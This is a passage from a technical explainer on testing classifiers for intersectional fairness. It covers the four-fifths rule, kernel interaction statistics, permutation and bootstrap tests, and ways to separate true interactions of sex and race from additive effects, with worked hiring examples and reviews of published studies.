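That is some evidence that single-attribute results can be informative about a real model, but it comes from one classifier and one dataset, and it depends on the disparities showing up in the single attributes. When Molina and Loiseau generated random distributions with ten attributes, each single-attribute rate was an average over 512 groups, and these averages were all near one half. The sum was therefore close to zero however much the intersectional groups differed, and they left it off the plot. They advise against using their bounds and approximations when there is enough data to estimate u* directly, for instance when the sample includes at least one member of every group. Two yes/no attributes give only four groups, so an auditor should normally just compute the four rates.

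### Near-passes

Real audits don't require exact equality, so the brackets in the identity are usually small but not zero. Write d for the difference between the selection rate of everyone with a given attribute value and the overall rate. For a group with values a and b, the identity becomes

group's rate = q + [P(a) P(b) / P(a, b)] × (d_a + d_b) ± |c| / P(a, b).

Small disparities on the two attributes can therefore add up within one group, even without any interaction. With the same 1,000 applicants, a classifier might select 33.1% of men and 26.5% of women, and 31.3% of white people and 25.0% of Black people. Both ratios are 0.80, so it only just passes the four-fifths rule on each attribute. With c = 0, it selects 34.1% of white men and 23.3% of Black women, and the ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest is 0.68. Adding an interaction of c = −0.01 leaves the single-attribute rates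 unchanged, but it lowers the rate for Black women to 15% and raises the rate for Black men to 40%, which reduces the ratio to 0.38.

Even when the rates on each attribute are exactly equal, a very small interaction can break the four-fifths rule. Moving three selections per thousand applicants in each group leaves Black women with a ratio of 0.81, and moving four lowers it to 0.76. In a pool of only 1,000, a shift of four people could easily be due to chance.

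The verdict also depends on which tolerance the auditor applies. *MIFair* (2026), which describes a method for training fairer models, treats a gap of up to 0.2 in either direction as commonly accepted. In the worked example, setting c = −0.0096 gives a rate of 42% for Black men and 22% for Black women. The gap is exactly 0.2, so the classifier passes, but the impact ratio is 0.52.

If the rates for the intersectional groups stay within a given ratio of each other, so do the rates for each single attribute, but the reverse is false. The rate for each sex is an average over the races, so the ratio between the sexes can't be worse than the worst ratio among the four intersectional groups. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves this for any number of attributes under differential fairness, which limits the ratio between any two groups' probabilities of the same decision. An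 auditor who finds that all four groups pass the four-fifths rule therefore doesn't need to compare men with women separately.

This no longer works if the tolerance accounts for group size. Kearns and colleagues multiply the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and require the product to be at most γ for every group. They weight by size because nobody can estimate the rate of a tiny group accurately. But when the rates on each attribute are equal, the product is |c| for all four intersectional groups. A tolerance of γ = 0.04 would therefore pass the classifier in the extreme version of the example, where the product is 0.036 both for white men, whose rate falls by 8 points, and for Black women, whom the classifier never selects.

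Molina and Loiseau object to the weighting for this reason and illustrate it with a population of 991 groups. One group makes up 1% of the population and always receives the favourable decision. The other 990 make up 0.1% each. In the first scenario, each small group receives the favourable decision 50% of the time. In the second, half of the small groups always receive it and the other half never do. The largest weighted disparity is the same in both scenarios, because the 1% group determines it.

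Weighting can also hide a disparity on a single attribute. Suppose a classifier selects 70% of men and 30% of women regardless of race, in a population split evenly among four groups by sex and race. Each group's rate is 20 points from the overall rate, and each group is a quarter of the population, so its weighted gap is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. All four groups pass at γ = 0.05, although men and women are 40 points apart. In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn that models trained for subgroup fairness can fail on single attributes. They therefore add men, women and the other single-attribute groups to the groups that the model must treat equally. An auditor who uses a weighted tolerance or leaves out small groups likewise needs to test each single attribute separately.

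## Turning the measure into a hypothesis test

An auditor works from a sample of decisions, and c is almost never exactly zero in a sample. Even a fair lottery will usually give Black women a few more or fewer selections than their share. A hypothesis test estimates how often chance alone would produce an interaction as large as the observed one. The auditor needs a statistic that grows with the size of Δ_L, and a way to find which values are usual when the decisions are fair. Sejdinovic and colleagues build the statistic from kernels and find its usual values by shuffling the data.

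### Kernels and Gram matrices

A kernel is a function that takes two values and returns a number measuring how similar they are. The simplest one returns 1 if the values are equal and 0 if they are not, which suits sex, race or a yes/no decision. For ages and scores, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two values and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Kernels must also be symmetric and positive definite. Positive definiteness guarantees that the squared sizes computed from them are never negative.

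For a sample of n people, a Gram matrix is an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is the kernel value for persons i and j, which measures their similarity. An audit with two protected attributes has three such matrices: K for sex, L for race and M for the predictions.

The next step is to centre each matrix. From every entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole matrix. The centred matrix, written K̃, has positive entries for pairs who are more alike than the averages suggest and negative entries for pairs who are less alike. The statistic multiplies the three centred matrices entry by entry (an operation written ∘), adds up all the entries of the result and divides by n²:

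(1/n²) × sum of all entries of K̃ ∘ L̃ ∘ M̃.

Sejdinovic and colleagues prove that this is the squared size of the sample's Δ_L, as measured by the kernels. With the equal/unequal kernel, it is the sum of the squares of Δ_L over all combinations of sex, race and decision.

Four applicants are enough to see it work. Suppose that a classifier selects a Black man and a white woman and refuses a Black woman and a white man. Each variable splits the four people in half, so every centred entry is +1/2 for a match and −1/2 for a mismatch. These are the Black woman's entries:

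| Compared with | Sex | Race | Decision | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herself | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/8 |
| White woman | +1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1/8 |
| Black man | −1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | +1/8 |
| White man | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 | +1/8 |

The other three rows are the same, so the 16 products add up to 2 and the statistic is 2/16 = 1/8. If the classifier had selected the two women instead, it would have a disparity by sex but no interaction. Half of the products would then be −1/8, and the statistic would be zero.

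### What each centring removes

With two variables, it makes no difference whether the analyst centres one matrix or both. With three, Sejdinovic and colleagues show that each centring changes the hypothesis. Centring a variable's matrix makes the statistic zero whenever that variable is independent of the other two together. In an audit, the centrings strip away the parts of a subgroup disparity one at a time:

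| Centred matrices | What the statistic measures |
| --- | --- |
| Predictions | The whole departure from intersectional parity |
| Predictions and race | What is left after removing the gap between men and women |
| Predictions, race and sex | What is left after also removing the gap between races, which is Δ_L |

Centring the race matrix subtracts whatever would remain if race had no connection with the other two variables. A gap between men and women that is the same for every race would remain, so centring removes it.

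### When an auditor needs a kernel

For three yes/no variables, the matrices are unnecessary. Code each variable as 0 or 1, as before, with means p1, p2 and q. Under the equal/unequal kernel, the centred entry of the sex matrix for persons i and j works out to 2(A1ᵢ − p1)(A1ⱼ − p1), and the other two matrices have the same form. Multiplying the three gives 8tᵢtⱼ, where

tᵢ = (A1ᵢ − p1)(A2ᵢ − p2)(Ŷᵢ − q).

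The average of tᵢ over the sample is c, so summing 8tᵢtⱼ over all pairs and dividing by n² gives 8c². For the four applicants, c = −1/8 and 8c² = 1/8, which agrees with the matrix calculation.

Changing the kernel would not help. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that the statistic depends on a kernel only through the differences k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). A yes/no variable has only one pair of distinct values, so changing the kernel multiplies the statistic by a constant, which has no effect on a test that compares the statistic with its values on shuffled data. A linear kernel, which multiplies the two values together, gives c² instead of 8c². *FairSplit* (2026), a fair classification method, uses the two-variable version of this fact, in which the standard kernel measure of dependence with linear kernels reduces to a sum of squared covariances.

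Kernels become useful when a variable has more than two values. Suppose sex and race are independent and evenly divided, and a scoring tool gives every Black woman and every white man a 50. It gives each white woman and each Black man either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The average score is 50 in all four groups, so the third central moment is zero and a linear kernel does not detect the dependence. Men and women also have identical score distributions, as do Black and white people. But an employer who interviews only people with scores above 90 would interview no Black women or white men. A Gaussian kernel on the scores detects the dependence because it responds to the whole distribution, not just the mean. With enough data, a test using such a kernel will detect any non-zero Δ_L.

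For age, a Gaussian kernel treats people aged 49 and 50 as nearly alike, so the auditor doesn't have to choose age bands. For attributes with many values, such as race recorded in six categories, the equal/unequal kernel covers every combination of attribute values in one test. Sejdinovic and colleagues point out that the traditional alternative is to test a separate interaction term for each combination, and each extra test adds a chance of a false positive. Kernels also exist for text and other structured data.

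Many implementations set the bandwidth to the median distance between people in the sample. For a yes/no attribute, that median is zero unless the two values are almost equally common, and a zero bandwidth makes the Gaussian formula divide by zero.

### Shuffling the predictions

A permutation test finds the usual values of the statistic by breaking the link between decisions and attributes on purpose. To test intersectional parity, the auditor shuffles the predictions and leaves everything else alone:

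1. Compute the statistic on the real data.
2. Shuffle the column of predictions, so that each person receives the prediction of a randomly chosen person. Keep each person's sex and race together.
3. Recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

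Shuffling changes only which people are selected. It preserves the number of selections and the number of people in each intersectional group, and therefore the correlation between sex and race. Under intersectional parity, the real assignment is statistically no different from the shuffled ones, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time.

In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, shuffling gives c a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.0029. The mild version moved ten selections per group, so c was −0.01. That is 3.4 standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would put c at least that far from zero. A shift of four selections per group is enough to break the four-fifths rule, but about 17% of shuffles produce a shift at least that large.

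A small p-value is evidence against intersectional parity, but it doesn't prove that the interaction is the cause, because shuffling the predictions also removes any gap between men and women or between races. A test of the interaction alone has to preserve those single-attribute effects.

### Shuffling the wrong columns

Which columns are shuffled determines which hypothesis is tested. *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions* (2023) points out that the Lancaster statistic can also test joint independence. For that test, Sejdinovic and colleagues shuffle two of the three columns separately, which has the same effect as shuffling all three. This shuffling breaks the link between sex and race as well as their links with the decision.

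An auditor who mistakenly shuffles the attributes separately can flag a fair lottery as unfair. Suppose that 10% of applicants were born abroad, 10% speak another language at home, 8% are in both groups, and the employer chooses by lot. In a large sample, the standard deviation of c is about 2.4 times as large as it would be if the two attributes were independent, as they are after separate shuffles. A test meant to reject 5% of the time would therefore reject about 42% of the time. With other attributes, the test can reject too rarely. A statistic built for joint independence would do even worse, because it measures the correlation between the attributes directly.

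Lee and colleagues describe both kinds of shuffle for models trained to be fair. One permutes the protected attributes as a block, which preserves the relationships among them and is equivalent to permuting the predictions. The other also breaks the dependence among the attributes, so only the block version tests what an auditor wants to know.

Sejdinovic and colleagues also test the broader hypothesis that at least one of the three variables is independent of the other two together. To test this factorisation hypothesis, the analyst runs three permutation tests, shuffling only one variable in each, a different one each time, and rejects the hypothesis only if all three tests reject. Sejdinovic and colleagues apply Holm's correction for multiple testing, under which the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05.

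Rubenstein and colleagues show that this correction is unnecessary. If factorisation holds, at least one of the three hypotheses is true, and a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects that one at most 5% of the time, so the chance of rejecting all three is also at most 5%. Each p-value therefore only needs to be below 0.05, and in their experiments this simpler rule detected more real interactions.

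An auditor doesn't need the factorisation test in either form, because it cannot distinguish a fair lottery from a classifier that accepts only white applicants in a pool where sex and race are independent. Correcting for multiple tests does matter, however, if an auditor tests sex, race and the interaction separately and reports a problem when *any* of the three tests rejects, because each test adds to the chance of a false alarm. Holm's method is designed for this situation.

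### The attribute pair as one variable

The obvious alternative to the Lancaster statistic is a two-variable test that treats the pair (A1, A2) as a single variable. The standard kernel version is the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). Distance covariance, which Lee and colleagues use as a training penalty, is a special case of HSIC. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a version of HSIC scaled to lie between 0 and 1 to test whether a ranking depends on protected attributes.

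For the attribute pair, HSIC is

(1/n²) × sum of all entries of K ∘ L ∘ M̃.

The formula is the Lancaster statistic with K and L left uncentred, so it measures the whole departure from intersectional parity. With yes/no variables and the equal/unequal kernel, it is twice the sum, over the four groups, of [group's share × (group's selection rate − overall rate)]². If selection rates are exactly equal across each attribute taken separately, this is also 8c².

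The two tests can still disagree. In the mild version of the example with 1,000 applicants, both statistics are 0.0008, but the p-value is about 0.05 for HSIC and about 0.0006 for the Lancaster statistic. Shuffling the predictions creates small accidental gaps between men and women and between Black and white people, which raise HSIC but don't affect the Lancaster statistic. The average over shuffles is about 0.00028 for HSIC and 0.00007 for the Lancaster statistic, so a value of 0.0008 is less unusual for HSIC. An ordinary chi-squared test of the four selection rates gives a p-value of about 0.006. It does better than HSIC here because it gives more weight to disparities in small groups.

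The advantage reverses when the disparity appears in single attributes. If a classifier favours men of every race equally, and sex and race are independent, there is no three-way interaction for the Lancaster statistic to detect, but HSIC will detect the disparity given enough data.

Sejdinovic and colleagues compared the two approaches on two artificial datasets. In both, X, Y and Z are lists of p numbers, with X and Y drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. The dependence involves only the first number in each list, and the rest are noise, so it becomes harder to find as p grows.

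- **Dataset A** is a continuous version of the two coins. The first number in Z is positive if the first numbers in X and Y have the same sign and negative if they differ, and its size is random. The three variables are independent in pairs but not jointly.
- **Dataset B** has dependence at both levels. The first number in Z is X₁², Y₁² or X₁Y₁, each with probability 1/3, plus a little noise. Z depends on X alone and on Y alone, but more strongly on the two together.

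The experiments used Gaussian kernels with the median distance as bandwidth, and permutation tests at the 5% level. In tests of whether Z is independent of the pair (X, Y), which corresponds to intersectional parity, the HSIC test lost power faster than the Lancaster test as p increased in both datasets. The Lancaster statistic was also better at detecting a failure of joint independence than a statistic designed for that purpose, except in dataset B when p was between 1 and 5. In the factorisation test, the Lancaster statistic outperformed both a set of three HSIC tests and a kernel test of whether X and Y are independent given Z, especially in dataset A.

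These results apply only partly to an audit of sex and race, which has no noise dimensions. They apply more closely to an audit in which one variable is text represented by hundreds of numbers, few of them relevant.

Rubenstein and colleagues found the same pattern in data collected over time. When only the sign of the product XY influenced Z, the Lancaster test could detect much weaker effects than HSIC could. When X and Y each pushed Z up or down separately, HSIC was more sensitive. They call it curious that a change in centring makes so much difference, and they call for a formal account of when each test performs better. The example with 1,000 applicants suggests part of the answer, at least for yes/no variables. Centring K and L discards the single-attribute gaps, which removes noise if the real disparity lies elsewhere but loses evidence if the disparity is in those gaps.

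An auditor who has already compared outcomes by sex and by race should prefer the Lancaster statistic, because it concentrates on the three-way dependence those comparisons miss. For a single overall test of parity, HSIC or the chi-squared test is safer.

### Decisions made over time

Shuffling assumes that, if the classifier is fair, each person was equally likely to receive any of the predictions. This assumption can fail when each observation depends on earlier ones. Suppose an employer selects more people in weeks with many vacancies, and recruitment campaigns bring in women and men in waves. A busy week may coincide with a wave of women by chance. Shuffling breaks up both the weeks and the waves, so the shuffled data rarely contain a coincidence as large as the real one, and the test gives a false positive. This problem arises only when both the decisions and the attributes come in runs,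 so the shuffle remains valid if either is in random order.

Rubenstein and colleagues showed the failure with three unrelated series, in which each value was a fraction of the previous value plus new random noise. For each fraction, they ran 200 tests on series of 1,000 observations. As the fraction increased, the false positive rate of the permutation test rose far above the intended 5%.

Their solution is the wild bootstrap, which leaves the data in order. Each observation gets a random weight, and neighbouring observations get similar weights, which preserves runs in the data. The analyst multiplies each entry of the combined matrix by the weights of its two observations, adds up the results, and repeats this with new weights to obtain the usual range of the statistic. In the same experiment, the wild bootstrap kept the false positive rate under control. The method assumes that the process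 is stable over time and that the dependence between observations fades quickly as the gap between them grows. If the vendor retrained the classifier halfway through the audit period, the first assumption would be violated.

They also tried the method on exchange rates among the pound, the dollar and the euro, recorded every five minutes. Any two of these rates should determine the third, and the Lancaster test rejected all three factorisations, with p-values of 0 from 10,000 bootstrap samples. They then shifted one series by 800 observations, which cut its link to the other two but left those two dependent on each other. The test no longer rejected the factorisations, with p-values between 0.20 and 0.27. This was the correct result, because the shifted data resemble a fair lottery among applicants whose sex and race are correlated, with no three-way dependence.

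### Tests without shuffling

Computing a kernel statistic takes time proportional to n², and a permutation test repeats at least part of that work for every shuffle. The running time hardly matters for yes/no variables, because c requires only a few counts, but it does matter for scores and text, or when an analyst wants to test thousands of combinations of variables.

Liu and colleagues avoid shuffling by splitting the sample in half. They compute similarities only between people in different halves and centre each half on its own average. The statistic, divided by an estimate of its standard error, has an approximately standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, so the auditor can compare it with a fixed threshold, which is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. The auditor computes a different statistic for each hypothesis, rather than shuffling a different variable. A test of intersectional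 parity requires only the statistic that singles out the prediction.

On datasets A and B, with 500 observations, their test took 0.082 seconds, while a Lancaster test with 100 permutations took 7.6 seconds. Their test was marginally less powerful. They also applied their methods to groups of two to five stocks from the S&P 500. This analysis took about eight hours on a 2015 desktop computer, and they estimate that permutation tests would have taken at least two weeks.

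Splitting the data reduces the test's power, which is easier to see with yes/no variables. Before scaling, the statistic is 8 times the value of c in one half multiplied by the value of c in the other. After scaling, it is the first half's c divided by its standard error, and the second half supplies only the expected sign. In the mild example with 1,000 applicants, this test would detect the interaction about 78% of the time, compared with 93% for the permutation test. Liu and colleagues suggest permutations for samples of 50 or fewer with up to five variables, and recommend their own method otherwise. For yes/no attributes, though, the permutation test is already fast, so an auditor has no reason to give up the extra power at any sample size. Their method also assumes independent observations, so it doesn't solve the problem of data collected over time.

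Laumann, Liu and Barahona (2026), in *A Martingale Kernel Independence Test*, avoid the split for two-variable tests by taking the observations in order and comparing each one only with those before it. If the two variables are independent, each new comparison averages approximately zero whatever came before, and the scaled total again follows a standard normal distribution. In simulations, this version of HSIC and a related test of joint independence (which still needs a split) matched the false positive rates and power of permutation tests while running 25 to 60 times faster. An auditor with a large set of scores could use the two-variable test by treating each person's sex and race together as one variable and the score as the other.

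## Telling an interaction from two separate effects that add up

Suppose a classifier selects 40% of white men, 30% of white women, 30% of Black men and 20% of Black women. With enough applicants, a test that shuffles the predictions will correctly reject intersectional parity. But the gap between men and women is 10 points within each race, and the gap between white and Black people is 10 points within each sex, so sex and race don't interact. The two gaps add up to the 20-point difference between white men and Black women. An auditor can ask whether any intersectional group fares differently from the others, which is true here, and also whether any group fares differently from what its separate attributes predict, which is not.

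### The interaction contrast

Health researchers separate the two questions by naming the gaps. *Languishing in the crossroad?*, a review of research on mental health, calls the gap between the doubly disadvantaged and the doubly advantaged group the joint disparity. The gap between each middle group and the doubly advantaged group is a referent disparity. The excess intersectional disparity is the joint disparity minus the sum of the two referent disparities. In the example, the joint disparity is 20 points and each referent disparity is 10 points, so the excess is zero.

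Code women as 1 on A1 and Black people as 1 on A2, so that r11 is the selection rate of Black women and r00 that of white men. The excess is then

(r11 − r00) − (r10 − r00) − (r01 − r00) = r11 − r10 − r01 + r00.

This is the interaction contrast. It is zero when the gap between men and women is the same for both races. Any four rates fit the equation

selection rate = r00 + β·A1 + γ·A2 + δ·A1·A2,

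where β is the effect of being a woman among white people, γ is the effect of being Black among men, and δ is the interaction contrast.

If sex and race are independent among the applicants, the contrast and the Lancaster interaction measure the same thing. Put the equation into the third-moment formula for c. The terms with β and γ vanish, because each becomes a product of two averages, one of which is zero. What remains is

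c = p1(1 − p1) · p2(1 − p2) · δ.

For the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, the contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. In an evenly divided population, the multiplier is 1/16, so c = −1/8, as before.

### When the attributes are correlated

The averages no longer separate if sex and race are correlated, and purely additive effects can then produce a non-zero c. For a variable coded 0 or 1,

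(A1 − p1)² = (1 − 2p1)(A1 − p1) + p1(1 − p1).

Multiplying by (A2 − p2) and averaging leaves (1 − 2p1) times the covariance of the two attributes. The same step for A2 gives, when δ is zero,

c = cov(A1, A2) · [β(1 − 2p1) + γ(1 − 2p2)].

In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, 47% are women, 20% are Black, and the covariance is 0.026. A classifier with rates of 40%, 30%, 30% and 20% has β = γ = −0.1, so

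c = 0.026 × [−0.1(0.06) − 0.1(0.60)] ≈ −0.0017.

The contrast is exactly zero, but c is −0.0017. With 1,000 applicants, an auditor would rarely notice the difference, because chance alone gives c a standard deviation of about 0.003. With 50,000 applicants, −0.0017 is about four standard deviations from zero, so an auditor would almost always report an interaction that does not exist.

The discrepancy arises because the Lancaster formula predicts a group's selection rate by adding the single-attribute gaps and then adjusting the sum for the group's size. In this pool, the overall selection rate is 33.3%. The rate for women is 5.9 points lower, and the rate for Black people is 9.3 points lower. Black women make up 12% of applicants, compared with the 9.4% expected if race and gender were independent, so the formula multiplies the combined gap by 9.4/12 and predicts a rate of 21.4%. Their actual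 rate is 20%.

The same effect can hide a real interaction. If the classifier selected 23.6% of Black women and the other three rates stayed the same, the contrast would be 3.6 points but c would be zero.

Correlation between the attributes does not distort c when both divide the population evenly, because 1 − 2p is then zero. This is why c was zero in the earlier table with selection rates of 67%, 50%, 50% and 33%, even though sex and race were correlated. In other populations, an auditor who has found a disparity on either attribute should compute the contrast directly. Dividing the contrast by the sum of the reciprocals of the four group shares expresses it as a share of the population, like c. The result equals c when the attributes are independent, and it is zero whenever the effects add.

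### Adding or multiplying

The contrast assumes that separate effects add. They might multiply instead. Take a classifier that selects 40% of white men, 20% of white women, 20% of Black men and 10% of Black women. Being a woman halves the rate for both races, and being Black halves it for both sexes. On the multiplicative scale the measure of interaction is

(r11 × r00) / (r10 × r01) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.20) = 1,

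which means no interaction. On the additive scale the contrast is 0.10 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.40 = +0.10. Two losses of 20 points predict a rate of zero for Black women, so they do 10 points *better* than predicted, with an impact ratio of 0.25. No classifier could produce a surplus disadvantage on the additive scale here, because a selection rate cannot go below zero.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), written for epidemiologists, gives a real case in which the two scales point in opposite directions. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The additive contrast is about +3 percentage points, but the multiplicative measure is 0.78, below 1. Some disagreement is unavoidable. If the additive contrast is zero, then

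r11 × r00 − r10 × r01 = −(r10 − r00)(r01 − r00),

and the right-hand side is zero only if one of the attributes has no effect. Two attributes that both affect the outcome therefore interact on at least one of the two scales. To say that they interact on *some* scale is to say little more than that both have an effect.

The tutorial recommends reporting both scales but argues that the additive one should never be omitted, because it measures how many people are affected. Suppose a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group, but 100 doses cure three more people there and five more in the second. Auditors have another reason to prefer the additive scale, which is that the contrast only changes sign if they count refusals instead of selections. For the classifier with selection rates of 40%, 20%, 20% and 10%, the same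 switch changes the multiplicative measure from 1 to 0.84, so an interaction appears although no decision has changed.

### When both single-attribute checks pass

None of these choices matters if men and women have exactly equal selection rates and so do Black and white people. Each group's rate is then the overall rate plus or minus c/share, and substituting the four rates into the contrast gives

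δ = c × (sum of the reciprocals of the four group shares).

The sum is positive, so δ and c always have the same sign, and δ is zero exactly when c is. In the mild version of the earlier example, c = −0.01 corresponds to a contrast of −25.9 points.

The multiplicative measure gives the same result. If c is negative, Black women and white men are below the overall rate and the other two groups are above it, so r11 × r00 is smaller than r10 × r01. In the mild example the ratio is 0.43. The same argument works for odds, or for any other scale that preserves the order of the rates. The two audit questions also become the same question. When neither attribute shows a disparity on its own, the predicted rate for every group is the overall rate, so any departure from parity is a departure from that prediction.

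For two yes/no attributes, the distinction between an interaction and separate effects that add up matters only if at least one single-attribute check has shown some disparity, even one within tolerance.

### A null hypothesis that keeps the separate effects

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM GerryMandering* that many audits of language models report an interaction without testing for one. A common rule, which they call the single-attribute criterion, counts a combination as intersectional if it lies farther from the average than either of its attributes does alone. Suppose a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. A Muslim woman is then five points from the reference (the diagonal of a 3-by-4 rectangle), so the rule flags her group even though the two effects only add. The hiring classifier with rates of 40%, 30%, 30%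 and 20% also meets the criterion, because Black women are 13.3 points below the overall rate, farther than women or Black people as a whole.

The usual significance test makes it even harder to tell an interaction from two separate effects. Auditors shuffle the identity labels, which removes the separate effects from the shuffled data, so the real data look extreme by comparison even if the attributes don't interact.

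Rahul and colleagues propose a replacement, the Additive Intersectional Screen. It first fits a regression with one coefficient for every value of every attribute and no interaction terms. Each group's score is how far its average answers are from the regression's prediction. Regression correctly accounts for correlation between attributes. In the hiring example, it recovers the two effects of −10 points and predicts 20% for Black women. Adding the raw gaps for women and Black people would instead predict 18.1%.

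The significance test uses the Freedman–Lane null, named after the statisticians who published the idea in 1983:

1. Split each person's answers into the regression's prediction and a residual, which is whatever the prediction misses.
2. Keep the prediction, reverse the sign of the residual for a random half or so of the people, and add the two parts together again.
3. Refit the regression and recompute every group's distance.
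4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, in this case 2,000 times.

An interaction pushes the residuals of everyone in a group in the same direction, so randomly reversing the residuals' signs cancels it. The separate effects remain in every artificial dataset because they are part of the predictions. Because the screen tests hundreds of groups at once, it standardises the distances and flags a group only if its score exceeds the largest score in at least 95% of the artificial datasets.

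To check the method, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets of 738 groups each from real model answers, keeping the separate effects and removing all interactions. Any group flagged in these datasets was therefore a false positive. The single-attribute criterion with the usual shuffle flagged an average of 66.1 groups per dataset, and at least one in every dataset, while the screen flagged an average of 0.09. They then planted interactions of known size. The screen found 84% of them, while the single-attribute criterion found 32%, even with the Freedman–Lane null in place of the shuffle.

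The old criterion's false alarms came from the shuffle, since it made only 0.03 false flags per dataset with the new null. Its misses came from the way it measures distance, which made it miss interactions at right angles to the separate effects, such as a change in extraversion when the separate effects concern anxiety. When the planted interaction was moderate and pointed that way, the old criterion found none and the screen found 53%. When the interaction pointed along the separate effects, the old criterion did slightly better than the screen, at 43% against 38%. A selection rate is a single number, so an interaction in it cannot be at right angles to the separate effects, and this advantage of the screen does not carry over to an audit of hiring decisions.

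The 84% also favours the screen, because Rahul and colleagues planted a pattern that the screen had already found in real answers. They acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison. When they planted interactions of the same nominal size in randomly chosen groups and rounded the answers to whole numbers, the screen found 29.5% of them and the old criterion found 5.2%.

For two yes/no attributes and one decision, the auditor can use a simpler method and divide the contrast by its standard error. This also leaves the separate effects in place. In the mild example with 1,000 applicants, the contrast is −25.9 points with a standard error of about 7.5. Unlike the sign reversals, this method doesn't assume that residuals are as likely to be positive as negative. That assumption fails if a classifier selects 30% of a group, because the residuals are +0.7 for 30% of its members and −0.3 for the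 rest. The screen kept its error rate in simulations that broke this assumption, but those simulations used questionnaire answers, not yes/no decisions.

### Interactions made by rounding

Rounding can create an interaction from two separate effects that add up. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a hidden score of 2.2 on a questionnaire that accepts only whole numbers. Two attributes each add 0.2 to the score. With either one alone, the score is 2.4, which rounds to 2, but with both it is 2.6, which rounds to 3.

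In their simulations, rounding produced an interaction large enough to detect in about three of the 738 groups. The screen made at least one false flag in 40% of rounded datasets when they counted every flag as an error, and in 20% when they excluded flags in those groups. As a control, they kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, and the rate fell to 4.7%, close to the intended 5%. The extra flags therefore came from real departures from additivity in the rounded answers, even though the underlying scores have no interaction.

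A yes/no decision is the coarsest way to round a score. In a hypothetical example, hiring scores have a bell-shaped distribution and the cut-off selects 40% of white men. Being a woman lowers the score by half a standard deviation, and so does being Black, so Black women's scores are a full standard deviation lower. The classifier then selects 22.6% of white women, 22.6% of Black men and 10.5% of Black women, a contrast of +5.4 points. These differences in selection are real, but an auditor who sees only the decisions cannot conclude that the model does more than add the separate effects of sex and race.

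### What the screen found in language models

Rahul and colleagues applied the screen to 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indians, varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste, and asked each model to answer 82 personality and mental-health items about each person. On summary scores for nine traits, the screen flagged an average of 22 of the 738 groups (3.0%). On the individual items, it flagged 55 (7.5%). The single-attribute criterion with the usual shuffle flagged 52 groups on the summary scores, but only about nine were among the screen's 22.

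The interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation was the largest on the summary scores in every model. In a second experiment, the researchers changed only two labels in each description. They found this interaction again in all 13 models, and they also found one between caste and class in 12 of them. The main audit had missed the interaction between caste and class because too few descriptions combined the relevant castes and classes.

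The effects were small on any one scale. In a typical model, anxiety scores for queer transgender people were 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of the two labels would add up to. With reworded prompts, this difference shrank or disappeared in most models. Only about half of all flagged groups were flagged again in a new sample. The evidence for where interactions concentrate is therefore much stronger than the evidence for their direction.

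As Rahul and colleagues say, the screen does not measure harm, because the models were describing fictional people, not making decisions about real ones. It also removes the separate effects by design, so a model that rated all women as more anxious and all Muslims as more depressed, by the same amounts in every combination, would not be flagged.

### Metrics that mix the two

Common measures of intersectional fairness have the opposite limitation, because they measure the total disparity without identifying its source. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera (2025) generated five sets of 10,000 artificial loan decisions. The sets had, respectively, no bias, bias by a single attribute, separate biases by sex and race, a bias that applied only to their combination, and all of these biases together. They computed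 four metrics for these sets, including the ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest and the size-weighted disparity of Kearns and colleagues. The metrics gave higher values for the two separate biases than for the interaction alone, and the highest values when both were present.

The ranking depends on how strong each bias was. Kanubala and Valera set the coefficients to 0.85 and 0.90 for the separate biases and 2.00 for the interaction, and there is no neutral way to make the biases equally strong. They define a pure interaction as one in which the contrast is non-zero and neither attribute has an effect on average. Their interaction dataset does not fit this definition, because its bias term applies to only one of the four groups and so also shifts the averages for that group's sex and race. A single-attribute audit could detect those shifts.

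Their other result doesn't depend on the ranking. When they gradually strengthened either kind of bias, all four metrics rose steadily, so a given value could have come from either. Simple arithmetic shows this for the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest. The ratio is 0.25 for rates of 40%, 20%, 20% and 10%, where the contrast is +10 points, and also for rates of 40%, 40%, 40% and 10%, where only Black women lose out and the contrast is −30 points.

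### Whether "intersectional" means a surplus

Kanubala and Valera conclude that a metric should count as intersectional only if it isolates the non-additive part. Rahul and colleagues use the same definition for their screen, but call it a working definition rather than the theory's own. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* also treats effects that exceed the sum of their parts as the hallmark of intersectional disadvantage. It reports that disability adds more to the disadvantage of women and indigenous people than separate effects would predict, with interaction odds ratios of 1.07 and 1.10. The practical argument for this definition is that additive and interacting effects need different remedies. Removing the disparity by sex and the disparity by race makes every group equal only if the effects add without interacting.

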